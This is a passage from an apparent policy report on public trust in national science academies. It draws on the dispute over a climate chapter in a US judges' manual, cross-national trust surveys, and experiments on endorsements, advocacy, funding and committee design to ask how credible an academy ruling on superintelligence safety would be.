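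The House Republicans who raised debarment in May also complained that the chapter had not gone through a "fully independent, meaningful peer review" by scientists with differing views on climate science. They said this violated "Gold Standard Science", the Trump administration's name for its research standards.

Wentz and Horton reject the charge of bias and deny having applauded litigation as a way to advance political aims. They said in February that staff of both institutions, outside scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter, and that it met "the same rigorous standards as every other chapter", according to Mogensen in *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*. Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress asked the Federal Judicial Center to restore the chapter, arguing that "partisan actors should have no input" into what counts as reliable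 information. In their view, the chapter used a range of expert sources and helped judges decide how much weight each deserved.

The critics have the stronger argument about Burger. Peer review doesn't solve the problem of an undisclosed contributor, especially one whose firm stood to gain from the lawsuits, and the authors wrote their defence months before the emails came out. But the emails don't show that anything in the chapter was false. House investigators also chose which emails to publish, and a fuller record might look better or worse.

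The demand for reviewers with "differing views" is harder to assess. Reviewers who disagree with a report's authors can catch mistakes. But where nearly all specialists agree, giving each side equal weight would misrepresent the evidence, and a committee on superintelligence might not know in advance whether there was that much agreement on its question.

The manual's chapter also had two named authors under an oversight committee and was not a consensus study. A ruling on superintelligence would probably come from a larger committee that had to agree on its findings. A single hidden contributor would have less influence there, but this kind of attack would still be possible. Republicans also attacked the independence of the full committee members who wrote the endangerment review.

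### Why critics attack the process and then the money

A politician who dislikes a finding will usually find it easier to attack how an academy reached it than to dispute the science. Most voters can't evaluate a statistical method for attributing a heat wave to climate change, but they can understand that a lawyer for one side helped write the judges' guide. Annenberg's 2023 survey found that Americans doubt scientists' ability to overcome their biases much more than they doubt their competence. The relevant experts nearly always have past statements, grants or clients that a critic can cite as evidence of bias.

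Complaints about process also provide legal grounds for withdrawing money. An agency can't easily revoke a grant just because it dislikes a report's conclusion, but it can if the recipient broke the grant's conditions. Debarment likewise requires evidence that an organization is not a responsible partner. This helps explain why the attorneys general wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant restrictions, and why House Republicans invoked the administration's research standards.

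The threat can work even if nobody carries it out. An agency that isn't sure whether the Academies will be eligible for funding next year may take a new study elsewhere. Defending one chapter could also endanger all the Academies' many projects that are unrelated to climate change.

The Academies gave only the questions about process as their reason for removing the chapter, and the timing alone can't show whether the threat to their funding also played a part. They had kept the chapter online for five months after the attorneys general's first request, then removed it less than three weeks after the president ordered a review of their funding. But Shubin had replaced McNutt only that July, and a new leader might have reconsidered the chapter anyway. The Academies may also have learned about Burger's continuing role before the public did.

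### What the retreat may cost

The retreat did not satisfy the critics. The Federalist's *National Academy of Sciences Pulls Biased Climate Guide Used to Advise Judges* (2026) presented it as a long-overdue retraction and also accused those who wrote the manual's forensics section of left-wing bias. Comer called the Academies' process "corrupt" and feared that their review would be a "performative whitewashing" to protect their funding. If an academy's loudest critics treat a concession as proof of guilt, making one does little to win them over. Republicans who follow the dispute less closely might respond better to a candid review, but nobody seems to have polled them about it.

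The Academies also risked disappointing supporters who had praised them for standing by the chapter, and who could now reasonably think they had given in to the president. The distinction between process and science does not remove that suspicion, because taking the chapter off their website removed the science too. They could have left it up with a warning that a review was under way.

That distinction is also easy to miss. The Federalist and Mogensen both put the removal of the chapter in their headlines. Eos, a magazine published by a society of earth scientists, quotes the distinction in *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, but first describes the Academies as conducting a review "of the climate science chapter". A reader who stopped there could easily think the Academies were reconsidering the science.

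A reputation for yielding to pressure would weaken some later rulings much more than others. Suppose a government wants the academy to call a technology safe, and a listener thinks there is a probability q that the academy will give in. Otherwise, the listener expects it to reach the right answer nine times out of ten. The chances of a "safe" ruling are then

P("safe" ruling | safe) = q + (1 − q) × 0.9

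P("safe" ruling | unsafe) = q + (1 − q) × 0.1

For a listener who starts by putting the chance of safety at 0.30, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Chance that the academy gives in (q) | Belief in safety after "safe" | Belief in safety after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

When people suspect that an academy has yielded to the government, only the ruling the government wants becomes less believable, as with suspected industry influence. So if the government wanted superintelligence to go ahead, people who thought the academy had yielded over climate change would discount a "safe" ruling but could still believe an "unsafe" one. They would instead discount an "unsafe" ruling if the government wanted to keep a ban.

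The table applies only to people who believe that the pressure comes from the government. Comer and The Federalist think that the Academies serve environmental activists, so to them the removal of one chapter under threat is weak evidence that the Academies have become impartial. The removal could make Democrats more suspicious of rulings that suit a Republican administration without making Republicans more likely to believe rulings that go against it.

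## Trust in scientists and academies outside the United States

Outside the United States, people's political views usually do not predict well whether they trust scientists. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They found a link between trust and politics in only a minority of countries, and in some of those, unlike in the United States, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Average trust was moderately high, and no country had low trust overall.

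### What the 68-country survey found

The researchers asked 12 questions about four dimensions of trust, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall average was 3.62.

| Dimension | Average score | Example of a favourable answer | Share giving it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | Scientists are qualified to do high-impact research | 78 |
| Integrity | 3.58 | Most scientists are honest | 57 |
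| Benevolence | 3.55 | Most scientists care about people's well-being | 56 |
| Openness | 3.33 | Scientists pay attention to others' views | 42 |

People around the world therefore doubt scientists' motives and willingness to listen more than their ability, as Americans did in Annenberg's 2023 survey.

Among the 13 countries on a chart in Pearson's article, trust in scientists was highest in Egypt and India and lowest in Albania. China came near the middle of the full ranking, and Russia and Kazakhstan scored low. But only about 17% of the variation in trust was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

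Trust in scientists was not clearly higher in countries where people trusted their government more. The correlation was 0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). In some countries with a reputation for corruption, people trusted scientists much more than the government. An academy there might lose credibility by appearing close to the state.

The survey asked people to place their political views on two scales, left to right and liberal to conservative. The researchers found no credible link between trust in scientists and the left–right scale in 41 countries, or between trust and the liberal–conservative scale in 48. Right-leaning people trusted scientists less in Brazil and several Western countries, including Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom, but more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa.

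Niels Mede, who co-led the survey, suggested to Pearson that political leaders with different agendas have encouraged their voters to doubt scientists. If he is right, hostility to scientists isn't inherent to right-wing politics, and a party leader could create a divide in a country that doesn't yet have one.

The survey may have missed some divides. In the United States, it found a link with the liberal–conservative scale but none with the left–right scale, even though Pew's 2023 survey found a 25-point gap between the parties. Asking about left and right evidently missed this partisan divide, and it could have missed others elsewhere. A sample of 1,000 could also miss a weak link, though probably not a strong one, because a correlation in a sample that size has a standard error of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03.

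Religion and education, which helped sort Americans into more and less trusting parties, are also related to trust differently abroad. On average, religious people trusted scientists slightly more than others did, including in Muslim countries such as Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia. In most countries, people with degrees trusted scientists little or no more than people without them. If voters in such a country re-sorted themselves between parties by religion or education, this would not produce the partisan gap in trust that it helped produce in the United States.

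### Why scores from different countries are hard to compare

Average trust scores are comparable only if people with the same level of trust would give the same answers in every country, a condition that statisticians call scalar invariance. Comparing how strongly trust is related to politics in different countries requires a weaker condition, metric invariance, under which the same difference in trust changes answers by the same amount everywhere. Cologna and colleagues could assume neither condition, only that the questions grouped into the same four dimensions in each country. The difference between a score of 3.9 in one country and 3.6 in another might therefore reflect translation or a national habit of choosing the middle answer.

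The samples differed too. Nearly all the interviews were online, so the high scores for India and Nigeria may not reflect the views of people without internet access. In some countries, including India, Nigeria and Kenya, the researchers used English or French questionnaires, which probably attracted more educated people.

Scores from countries with little press freedom are even harder to interpret. People there may hesitate to criticize scientists who work for the state, even in an anonymous survey. They may also have heard little criticism, because journalists can't freely report on fraud or political interference in research. Two countries could both score 3.6 even though people in one have argued publicly about scientists for years and people in the other never have. Censorship doesn't guarantee a high score, as Russia shows, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed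 amount.

Research on Chinese politics shows how large the distortion can be. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published a study that used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese Communist Party. In this method, one group sees a list of harmless statements and another sees the same list with a sensitive one added. People report only how many statements they agree with, which hides their view of the sensitive one, but the difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. Support for the party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly and between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

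Scientists are a safer subject than the party, so China's score for trust in scientists is probably less inflated. But that score is weak evidence of trust in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy elects its members, as Western academies do, but it is a state institution under China's cabinet and runs a large network of research institutes. People asked about it might answer partly as if they were asked about the government. They would also have reason to treat its ruling on a politically important technology as the official position, and to discount the ruling unless it embarrassed the government.

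### Britain

Most people in Britain trust scientists, but supporters of Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, are much more suspicious of them than other voters. *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026) reports on a survey of 4,050 adults by the think tank More in Common and the research charity Wellcome. In November 2025, 84% had at least some trust in science. The share who trusted it "a lot" had fallen from 63% in 2020 to 34%, and the share with little or no trust had doubled from 6% to 12%.

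The fall in strong trust is probably smaller than it looks. The 2020 figure comes from a different survey, which reached 1,000 people by landline during the pandemic and included Northern Ireland. People often give more favourable answers to an interviewer than online. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, a chapter of the government-funded *Public Attitudes to Science 2025*, cites the polling firm's own yearly index of trust in professions. That index shows a slight decline in trust in scientists after the pandemic, then a recovery, and no long-term shift.

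The evidence of a political divide is stronger. Pickering, Hansen and colleagues' *Trust in scientists and doctors* (2025) surveyed 11,173 people in England and found that right-wing views predicted lower trust. Duffy, Cohen and Morini's *Trust in scientists* (2026) found that 63% of people in the UK had high trust in scientists, and that trust depended less on seeing scientists as experts than on believing they were "on the side of people like them". Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026) reports that 71% of Green supporters thought scientists were on the side of people like them, compared with 60% of Labour, 50% of Conservative and 32% of Reform supporters.

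The 39-point gap between the Greens and Reform is wider than the American partisan gap, but it compares the two extremes of a multiparty system. Labour and the Conservatives, which have traditionally governed Britain, are 10 points apart. Green and Reform supporters differ much more over climate scientists, in whom 84% of Green supporters and 19% of Reform supporters have high trust.

Reform supporters mainly distrust scientists' motives. Half of them think scientists conspire with politicians and businesses, compared with 27% of the public. In the More in Common survey, 45% of Reform voters and 29% of the public said that science was too concerned with social and political causes, according to Times Higher Education's *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear*.

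More in Common, which divides the population into seven groups by their values, also polled 142 people working in science. The two most left-leaning groups included 65% of the scientists, compared with 33% of the public. The sample is small and unweighted, with a margin of error of at least 8 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a 32-point difference. People who think scientists lean left are probably right about scientists' values, but this doesn't show that scientists' findings are biased.

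Another poll gives some reason to doubt that Reform voters have turned against science. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn't extend to science or universities* describes an August 2026 report that found that all groups of voters, including Reform's, have high trust in people who speak for research. But the report called public support for research funding "shallow".

How much British people trust a scientist depends heavily on who employs the scientist. Ipsos asked whether people trusted scientists in different jobs to follow the rules of their profession. The table shows the share who trusted them a great deal or a fair amount.

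| Scientists' employer | Trust in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| Universities | 87 |
| Charities | 84 |
| Environmental groups | 77 |
| Government | 69 |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 60 |
| Other private companies | 48 |

Since 2019, trust had fallen from 76% for government scientists and from 57% for scientists at other private companies. The survey's move online in the meantime doesn't easily explain the falls, since scores for the remaining employers were broadly stable. An academy committee of university researchers would start with an advantage, which it might lose if it included scientists from AI companies.

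According to Ipsos' *Responsible science*, 82% of people in Britain think it important to have some scientists with no links to business. The report also found that 65% say funders' interests often put scientists' independence at risk, the lowest share since Ipsos first asked in 2005. In the More in Common survey, 36% said that funders ultimately shape scientists' research agendas and conclusions, but 69% of this group still trusted scientists to give accurate information.

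In Ipsos' *Consumption of science*, 48% of people are unsure whether the information they hear about science is generally true, while 40% think it is and 9% disagree. Those who trust it cite the scientific process (27%) or particular sources (22%) as a reason more often than checking the facts themselves (11%). A well-known academy could be one of those sources.

None of these figures measures trust in the Royal Society. The Society drew on *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* for a recent report, but that survey shows only how people feel about scientists in general. The Society's members mostly work in universities, which should help it earn trust, but it also receives a large government grant, and it is unclear how people would weigh the two. Polls taken after the academies' 2012 ruling on shale gas don't settle this, because they measured opinion on fracking rather than trust in the academies.

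Scientists who appear beside ministers can gain trust among some people and lose it among others. In Britain, More in Common found that socially conservative voters who want security thought better of the scientists who worked on COVID-19 than of scientists in general, while voters who want to overhaul the country's institutions thought worse of them. In focus groups, the most suspicious people were those who saw no separation between scientists and the government.

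### Germany and the Leopoldina's call for a lockdown

On 8 December 2020, as deaths from COVID-19 rose, Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, published a short statement in which it called a hard lockdown absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view. It recommended that from 14 December schools drop compulsory attendance, people work from home where possible, and sports and cultural groups stop meeting. From 24 December until at least 10 January, it wanted all shops closed except those selling essentials, and people to see only a very small circle of others.

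The next day Chancellor Angela Merkel cited the academy's advice in parliament to argue for stricter rules, while members of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) heckled her. On 13 December she and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to close schools and most shops from 16 December, so the shops closed eight days earlier than the academy had proposed. The statement gave Merkel an argument to use with reluctant state leaders, but infections were already rising and Saxony had announced its own lockdown, so Germany might have closed down at about the same time without it.

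Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science and a member of the Leopoldina, asked its president to withdraw the statement. He objected that scientists disagreed about lockdowns and that facts alone could not justify one, because the decision also involved values such as freedom. He thought the academy had used the authority of science to support a political choice. The contributors included Lothar Wieler, the head of the government's public health institute, which made the academy look less independent. Wieler's involvement and the convenient timing don't show that the government ordered the statement.

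Esfeld was right about the wording, whether or not the lockdown was justified. Scientists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but calling it necessary meant judging that preventing them mattered more than the harm to children, businesses and lonely people. Herrick and colleagues warn British scientists against presenting such trade-offs as "the science". An academy that called a ban on superintelligence scientifically necessary would make the same mistake.

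The Leopoldina's statement did not visibly reduce Germans' trust in science. In the Wissenschaftsbarometer, a regular survey by the organization Wissenschaft im Dialog, the share who trusted science and research rose from 46% in 2019 to 73% in April 2020. About half of that rise had faded by November 2020, just before the statement, when the share was 60%. It was 61% in 2021 and 55% in 2024. These national figures measure trust in science in general, so trust in the academy could still have fallen among opponents of the lockdown. AfD supporters also trust science much less than supporters of the other main parties do, and the Greens' supporters usually trust it most.

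Germans trust scientists somewhat less than the French and Swedes do. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey of seven European countries, found that the odds of trusting scientists were 0.79 times the French odds in Germany and 1.41 times the French odds in Sweden. For example, if 70% of French people trusted scientists, these ratios would imply about 65% in Germany and 77% in Sweden.

In Germany, as in Britain, dependence on funders is one of the main reasons people give for distrusting scientists. In the EU's 2021 Eurobarometer survey, about half of respondents agreed that people could no longer trust scientists to tell the truth about controversial issues because scientists rely on industry money. In the latest Eurobarometer on science, published in 2025, 43% of respondents in 35 countries said scientists were bad at communicating, according to Pearson, but clearer communication would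 not reassure people who think industry paid for the findings it wanted.

A government can't expect to make a policy popular just by citing an academy. In a paper for the British Academy, Oliver and Pearce conclude that using science does not in itself make people trust a policy more, and that people trust institutions and processes they see as competent, honest and fair.

### Whether people would believe a foreign or joint ruling

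A ban on superintelligence would probably need several countries to enforce it, so one country's academy might have to persuade people in another. The experiments on consensus messages do not show whether an academy could do this. Even the 27-country test used a message about what climate scientists in general had concluded, not what a domestic or foreign academy had said. A direct test would give people in several countries the same ruling and vary only whether it came from their own academy, a foreign one or both.

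Focus groups offer limited evidence that people judge a foreign source partly by its politics, as they do a domestic one. More in Common spoke to British voters in 2025, soon after Donald Trump linked the use of paracetamol in pregnancy to autism. Only the group most drawn to radical change thought there might be some truth in his claim. One participant said he would generally trust a Nobel laureate but would be more cynical about a far-right American organization that backed Trump and opposed vaccines. British voters who have never heard of the US National Academies might judge the academies' ruling by their own opinion of the American government.

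An international body might avoid this problem. Many people in Britain told Ipsos that global institutions should help set the rules for scientists. But academies from different countries can agree and still fail to persuade governments. In 2013 the European Academies' Science Advisory Council, which represents the national academies of EU countries, urged the EU to reconsider its restrictive approach to genetically modified crops. Two years later, more than half of EU countries used a new law to keep such crops out of all or part of their territory.

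Joint statements can also lead to public disputes when the academies describe them differently. In June 2005 the academies of the G8 countries, Brazil, China and India called for prompt action on climate change. The Royal Society used the statement in a press release to criticize President George W. Bush's climate policy. Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, complained that the release was misleading and had undone much of the careful work behind the statement. An American who heard about the dispute could have taken the statement for a foreign attack on the president.

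In September 2020, an international commission organized by the US academies of science and medicine and the Royal Society set a closer precedent for a ruling that superintelligence is not yet safe. It concluded that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited human embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. But this conclusion faced much less opposition than a ruling against superintelligence would, because few people were demanding edited embryos and no large industry was selling them.

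In theory, a second academy's ruling adds the most information when its mistakes are independent of the first academy's. In the earlier example, one "safe" ruling raised the trusting listener's belief in safety from 0.30 to 0.79. A second "safe" ruling from an academy that errs independently would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising that belief to 0.97. If the two academies always make the same mistakes, because they rely on the same studies or the same few experts, the second ruling adds no information.

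Separate reports from the American and Chinese academies that reach the same conclusion should therefore be more convincing than a joint statement, whose text the academies would have to negotiate. A ruling should also be more persuasive when it goes against what the academy's own government wants. If the United States wanted superintelligence to go ahead and China wanted to stop it, a "safe" ruling would be more persuasive from the Chinese academy and an "unsafe" ruling from the American one. But if both governments wanted the same answer, agreement between the academies would do little to reassure a listener who suspected them of giving in to pressure.

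## What makes a ruling more or less believable

An academy can decide what to say about politics, who speaks for it, how much doubt to admit, whose money to accept and who sits on its committees. Experiments offer evidence on most of these choices, but nearly all the experiments used individual scientists or a journal instead of an academy. Very few tested how to put a committee together.

### Staying out of party politics

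In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how news of the endorsement affected trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, half of the 4,260 Americans in the study read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new page design. The table shows how much the endorsement changed each group's answers, in standard deviations.

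| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Nature's endorsement of Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal far more than it raised Biden supporters' trust. To a lesser extent, it also reduced trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody. When Zhang offered people articles about vaccines and new COVID-19 variants, the endorsement cut the share of Trump supporters who asked for Nature's from 37% to 23%. Nature lost this trust without noticeably changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

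The result for climate change is more encouraging. Participants read the 97% consensus message, attributed to Nature. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were about as likely to accept human-caused climate change as those who hadn't, even though they trusted the journal much less. Most of them had probably made up their minds years earlier. People know less about a new technology, so distrust of the source might do more harm there.

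The experiment's main weakness is that it showed everyone the endorsement and measured trust a few minutes later. Zhang points out that it doesn't establish that the real endorsement did this much harm, or that the harm lasts. Many people never heard of the endorsement, and others weren't surprised by it. Among Trump supporters, those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure that Nature had made one. A Bayesian would respond the same way, because old news is no reason to revise a belief. Republicans who already think the National Academies lean left would therefore lose less trust after another partisan statement, but they also have less trust to begin with.

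No academy is likely to endorse a candidate. The academies' presidents defended affirmative action in a 2023 statement, but that was a milder intervention, and Zhang didn't test anything like it. Zhang suggests testing whether criticizing a government without endorsing a candidate does the same damage.

### Recommending a policy

Scientists who argue for a policy seem to lose much less credibility than a journal that backs a candidate. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers at George Mason University showed a national sample of Americans Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. Five of the six advocacy statements did not harm the credibility of the scientist or of other climate scientists. The exception was a call for more nuclear power plants.

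Some of the same researchers then compared mild and controversial proposals. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by an invented scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger, another also proposed a law to warn the public, and a third proposed regulation or a mandate. The scientist lost credibility only when proposing mandatory yearly flu shots for everyone, by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. Proposing warnings about severe weather or climate change raised the scientist's credibility by almost 0.3 points.

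People in a pre-test rated the compulsory flu shot the most controversial of the proposals, so a recommendation may hurt credibility only when it is very unpopular. A ban on a technology that many people want would be more like the compulsory flu shot than a warning sign.

Scientists can lose more credibility through activism than through giving advice. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two American experiments in which each participant read about an activist scientist and a non-activist one. In the first, with 491 people, participants saw a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians as slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, but agreed with the scientist's message just as much. In the second, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains. Participants trusted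 that scientist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations less, and the scientist's whole field 0.25 less. Reading about both scientists makes the contrast hard to miss, so people who read about only the activist might react less strongly.

Other studies have found that activism does no harm to scientists' credibility or even improves it. *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust* (Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, 2024) reports a ten-country experiment with 8,441 people, which found that people trusted scientists more if the scientists engaged in public activism. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,000 Dutch people, but they read about planting greener gardens, which is not a very divisive cause. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal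 and Aron, 2025) studied 2,856 Americans and found that joining a protest harmed a scientist's credibility no more than endorsing one did. The experiment didn't include a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether, so it can't show whether joining or endorsing harms credibility compared with staying out.

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that advocacy's effects depend on its type, the audience and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* adds that the effects, good or bad, tend to be modest.

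Small average effects can hide a partisan split, however. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies, which found that liberals came to like scientists more and conservatives came to like them less. In their own first experiment, activism made no detectable difference to people with very high trust in science. An academy that campaigned for a policy could therefore lose some of the people it most needs to persuade, even if those who already trust it stayed supportive.

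Staying silent about politics may not make a committee look neutral either. Altenmuller (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, proposes that people trust scientists more when they think scientists share their politics. If that is right, a conservative who assumes that academy members are liberals will distrust a committee even if it never mentions politics.

### Who speaks for the academy

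Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, found that people from groups that have long trusted scientists less, such as women and rural residents, trust scientists more when the scientists share their background. They see these scientists as more caring and usually as more honest. Among people from more trusting groups, a scientist's background mostly doesn't affect trust.

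In one of the team's experiments, 1,120 people repeatedly chose between two invented experts, either to advise them about a vaccine or to be their doctor. The experts' traits varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each trait mattered. Greater experience raised an expert's chance of being chosen by nearly 25 percentage points. Sharing the participant's race raised it by about 9.5 points, religiosity by 7.5, gender by 4.5, and a rural or urban upbringing by 3. Matching the participant on all six personal traits, which also included education and class, raised it about as much as greater experience did.

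Female, Black and religious participants who saw more experts like themselves also ended the experiment with more trust in scientists generally. This matters for an academy because a committee of fifteen can include people from many backgrounds. The University of Rochester's *When people see themselves in science, they trust it more* reports that 92% of American scientists come from non-rural areas, so a committee chosen without regard to background would probably have at most one rural member.

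But choosing a doctor is more personal than judging a committee, and few voters will ever read a list of a committee's members. Representation also can't fully explain trust, since Asian Americans trust scientists whether or not the scientists resemble them. For a partisan dispute, the biggest gap in the experiment is that it didn't vary the experts' politics.

Vukašin Gligorić, Gerben van Kleef and Bastiaan Rutjens tried to raise American conservatives' trust in science with short messages, some of which featured conservative scientists. None of the messages worked. In AlphaGalileo's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), Rutjens says that stronger methods are needed to show people what science can contribute to their own lives. Putting one conservative on a committee might therefore do little to win over conservatives who hear about it only once.

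A speaker's expected position may matter more than their background. Republican politicians who contradicted their party on climate change were unusually persuasive, and Beall and colleagues call it well established that people put more trust in speakers who seem to be acting against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed arguments about the power of the courts to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was persuasive when he argued against his own interest for stronger courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones.

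An academy could use this by having a longtime critic of a technology announce that it is safe, or a longtime promoter announce that it isn't. Nobody seems to have tested this with an academy's report. It would work only if the audience knew the speaker's earlier position, and most scientists are not famous enough for that. Opponents could also call the speaker a turncoat. And someone who changes sides loses the advantage once people get used to the new position.

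### Admitting uncertainty

People generally like scientists who admit what they don't know. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, ran five studies with 2,034 participants in total. People trusted a scientist described as intellectually humble, meaning aware of possibly being wrong, more than one described as lacking humility. That difference may partly reflect distrust of arrogant scientists, and being described as humble by someone else is not the same as admitting doubt about a finding.

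Research on acknowledging uncertainty is less consistent. Pearson cites studies in which people found information more trustworthy when it acknowledged uncertainty than when it was overconfident. *Preregistration*, the published plan for an American experiment on trust in climate scientists, also says that acknowledging uncertainty helps on average, but notes that some studies found it did harm. It says the harm is hard to explain because the studies used different methods. The planned experiment will compare 20 messages on the same measures of trust, which should make it easier to see which ones work.

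How an academy admits uncertainty seems to matter. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, using facts such as unemployment figures. Giving a numerical range around a figure made people see it as less certain but barely reduced their trust in the figure or its source. Saying only that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more. An academy would probably do better to write "between 2% and 10%" than "considerable uncertainty remains".

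However, unemployment has a true value, and statisticians can use repeated surveys to judge roughly how far off their estimates might be. They have no such repeated measurements for the chance that a new technology causes a disaster. A committee that gave a range for that chance would be reporting its members' judgment, and a wide range could sound like an admission that they didn't know.

One reason for an academy to admit that its ruling might change is to protect trust if it does. In experiments during the pandemic, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty of COVID-19 forecasts could raise support for the science at first, but that support could fall if the forecasts were later reversed. Jamieson made a similar criticism of scientists during the pandemic. An academy that expects to revise its ruling should therefore accept slightly less trust at first. If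 it never has to revise the ruling, the warning will have reduced trust for no benefit.

Opponents can also quote an academy's admission of doubt against it, and Bolsen and Druckman's experiments suggest that such attacks can work. The experiments that support admitting doubt mostly measured reactions when no opponent was quoting the admission.

### Money from industry

Industry funding lowers trust even among experts. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American physicians to read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The odds that physicians would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. Physicians trusted industry trials less even when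 the methods were good. Voters know less about methods than physicians do, so they might rely even more on who funded a study.

Adding more respectable partners may not remove the distrust caused by a company's involvement in research. John Besley and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to judge research on the risks of genetically modified food or trans fats by teams drawn from a university, a government agency, a campaign group and a food company, in all 15 possible combinations. People judged a team less favorably when it included the company, regardless of the other partners.

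This suggests that an academy would gain more by refusing an interested company's money than by disclosing it, even though most people told Lupia and colleagues that they value disclosure. Disclosure is still better than silence, because a concealed tie does more damage if it comes out later, as Michael Burger's role in the judges' climate chapter did.

A company's employees are harder to exclude than its money because they may be the only people who have studied its newest product closely. An academy could keep them off the committee but question them in public as witnesses, so the committee would have their knowledge without giving them a vote. That is a sensible proposal, but Besley's study doesn't show how it would affect public trust, since participants judged research teams and weren't asked about witnesses.

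### Open evidence and citizens' panels

Fair procedures can build only limited trust. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) tested what makes people accept decisions by public authorities and found that fair procedures helped, but that getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. Their experiments concerned decisions, whereas a ruling is a claim about facts. Still, if a ruling came with a ban, people who wanted the technology would see it much like a decision.

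Publishing the evidence seems to help a little. Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 people in Germany and ran an experiment with another 588 to see whether people trust research more when scientists make their data and materials public. Both studies gave this some support, though the experiment's results were inconsistent. Openness did not make up for the trust lost to private funding. The National Academies already hold most of their evidence-gathering meetings in public, so they may gain little more trust from openness unless more people learn that they do this.

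A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot, who question experts and then publish their conclusions. The best evidence that other voters listen to such panels comes from Oregon. Twenty-four voters there spent several days in 2010 studying a ballot measure to impose longer minimum sentences on some repeat offenders. After hearing from both sides, 21 of them opposed the measure. The state printed their reasons in the official guide it sends to voters.

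John Gastil and colleagues then showed the panel's one-page statement to some voters in an online experiment. About two-thirds of people who hadn't seen the statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had. The measure nevertheless passed with 57% of the vote, probably because many voters never read the statement.

That is a much larger effect than a typical consensus message has, perhaps because few people had firm opinions about the measure or because the statement gave reasons. The voters on the panel also had no careers or grants at stake. A panel working alongside an academy committee could judge how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. But sentencing is not a technical subject, and if the panel disagreed with the committee, each side could quote the verdict it preferred. No study seems to have tested an academy ruling with and without a panel's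 endorsement.

### Putting opponents on the committee

There is even less evidence about committees that deliberately include people known to disagree with each other. Such committees resemble adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance to accept its result. Supporters reasonably expect outsiders to find such work more convincing, but no experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same academy verdict from a like-minded committee and from a divided one.

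The best result would be agreement among committee members from opposing sides. Critics couldn't say that the academy had picked members to get the answer it wanted, and each side would recognize someone it could trust. But the academy can't guarantee agreement, because any opponent who joins can prevent a unanimous report and may have outside supporters who would see signing it as a betrayal. The committee might then weaken its verdict to keep every member's support, or publish a dissent.

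How much a dissent reduces a listener's belief in a ruling depends on what the listener already suspected. The earlier formula for an academy that might give in to the government also applies here, with q as the probability that the academy chose members who would rule "safe" regardless of the evidence.

A suspicious listener might put q at 0.5 for a like-minded committee and at 0.1 for one that includes opponents. A trusting listener puts it at 0 for both. Suppose both think that a fairly chosen committee is right 90% of the time if it is unanimous and 80% of the time if it is divided. If each starts by putting the chance of safety at 0.30, a "safe" ruling leaves them with these beliefs:

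| Committee | Suspicious listener | Trusting listener |
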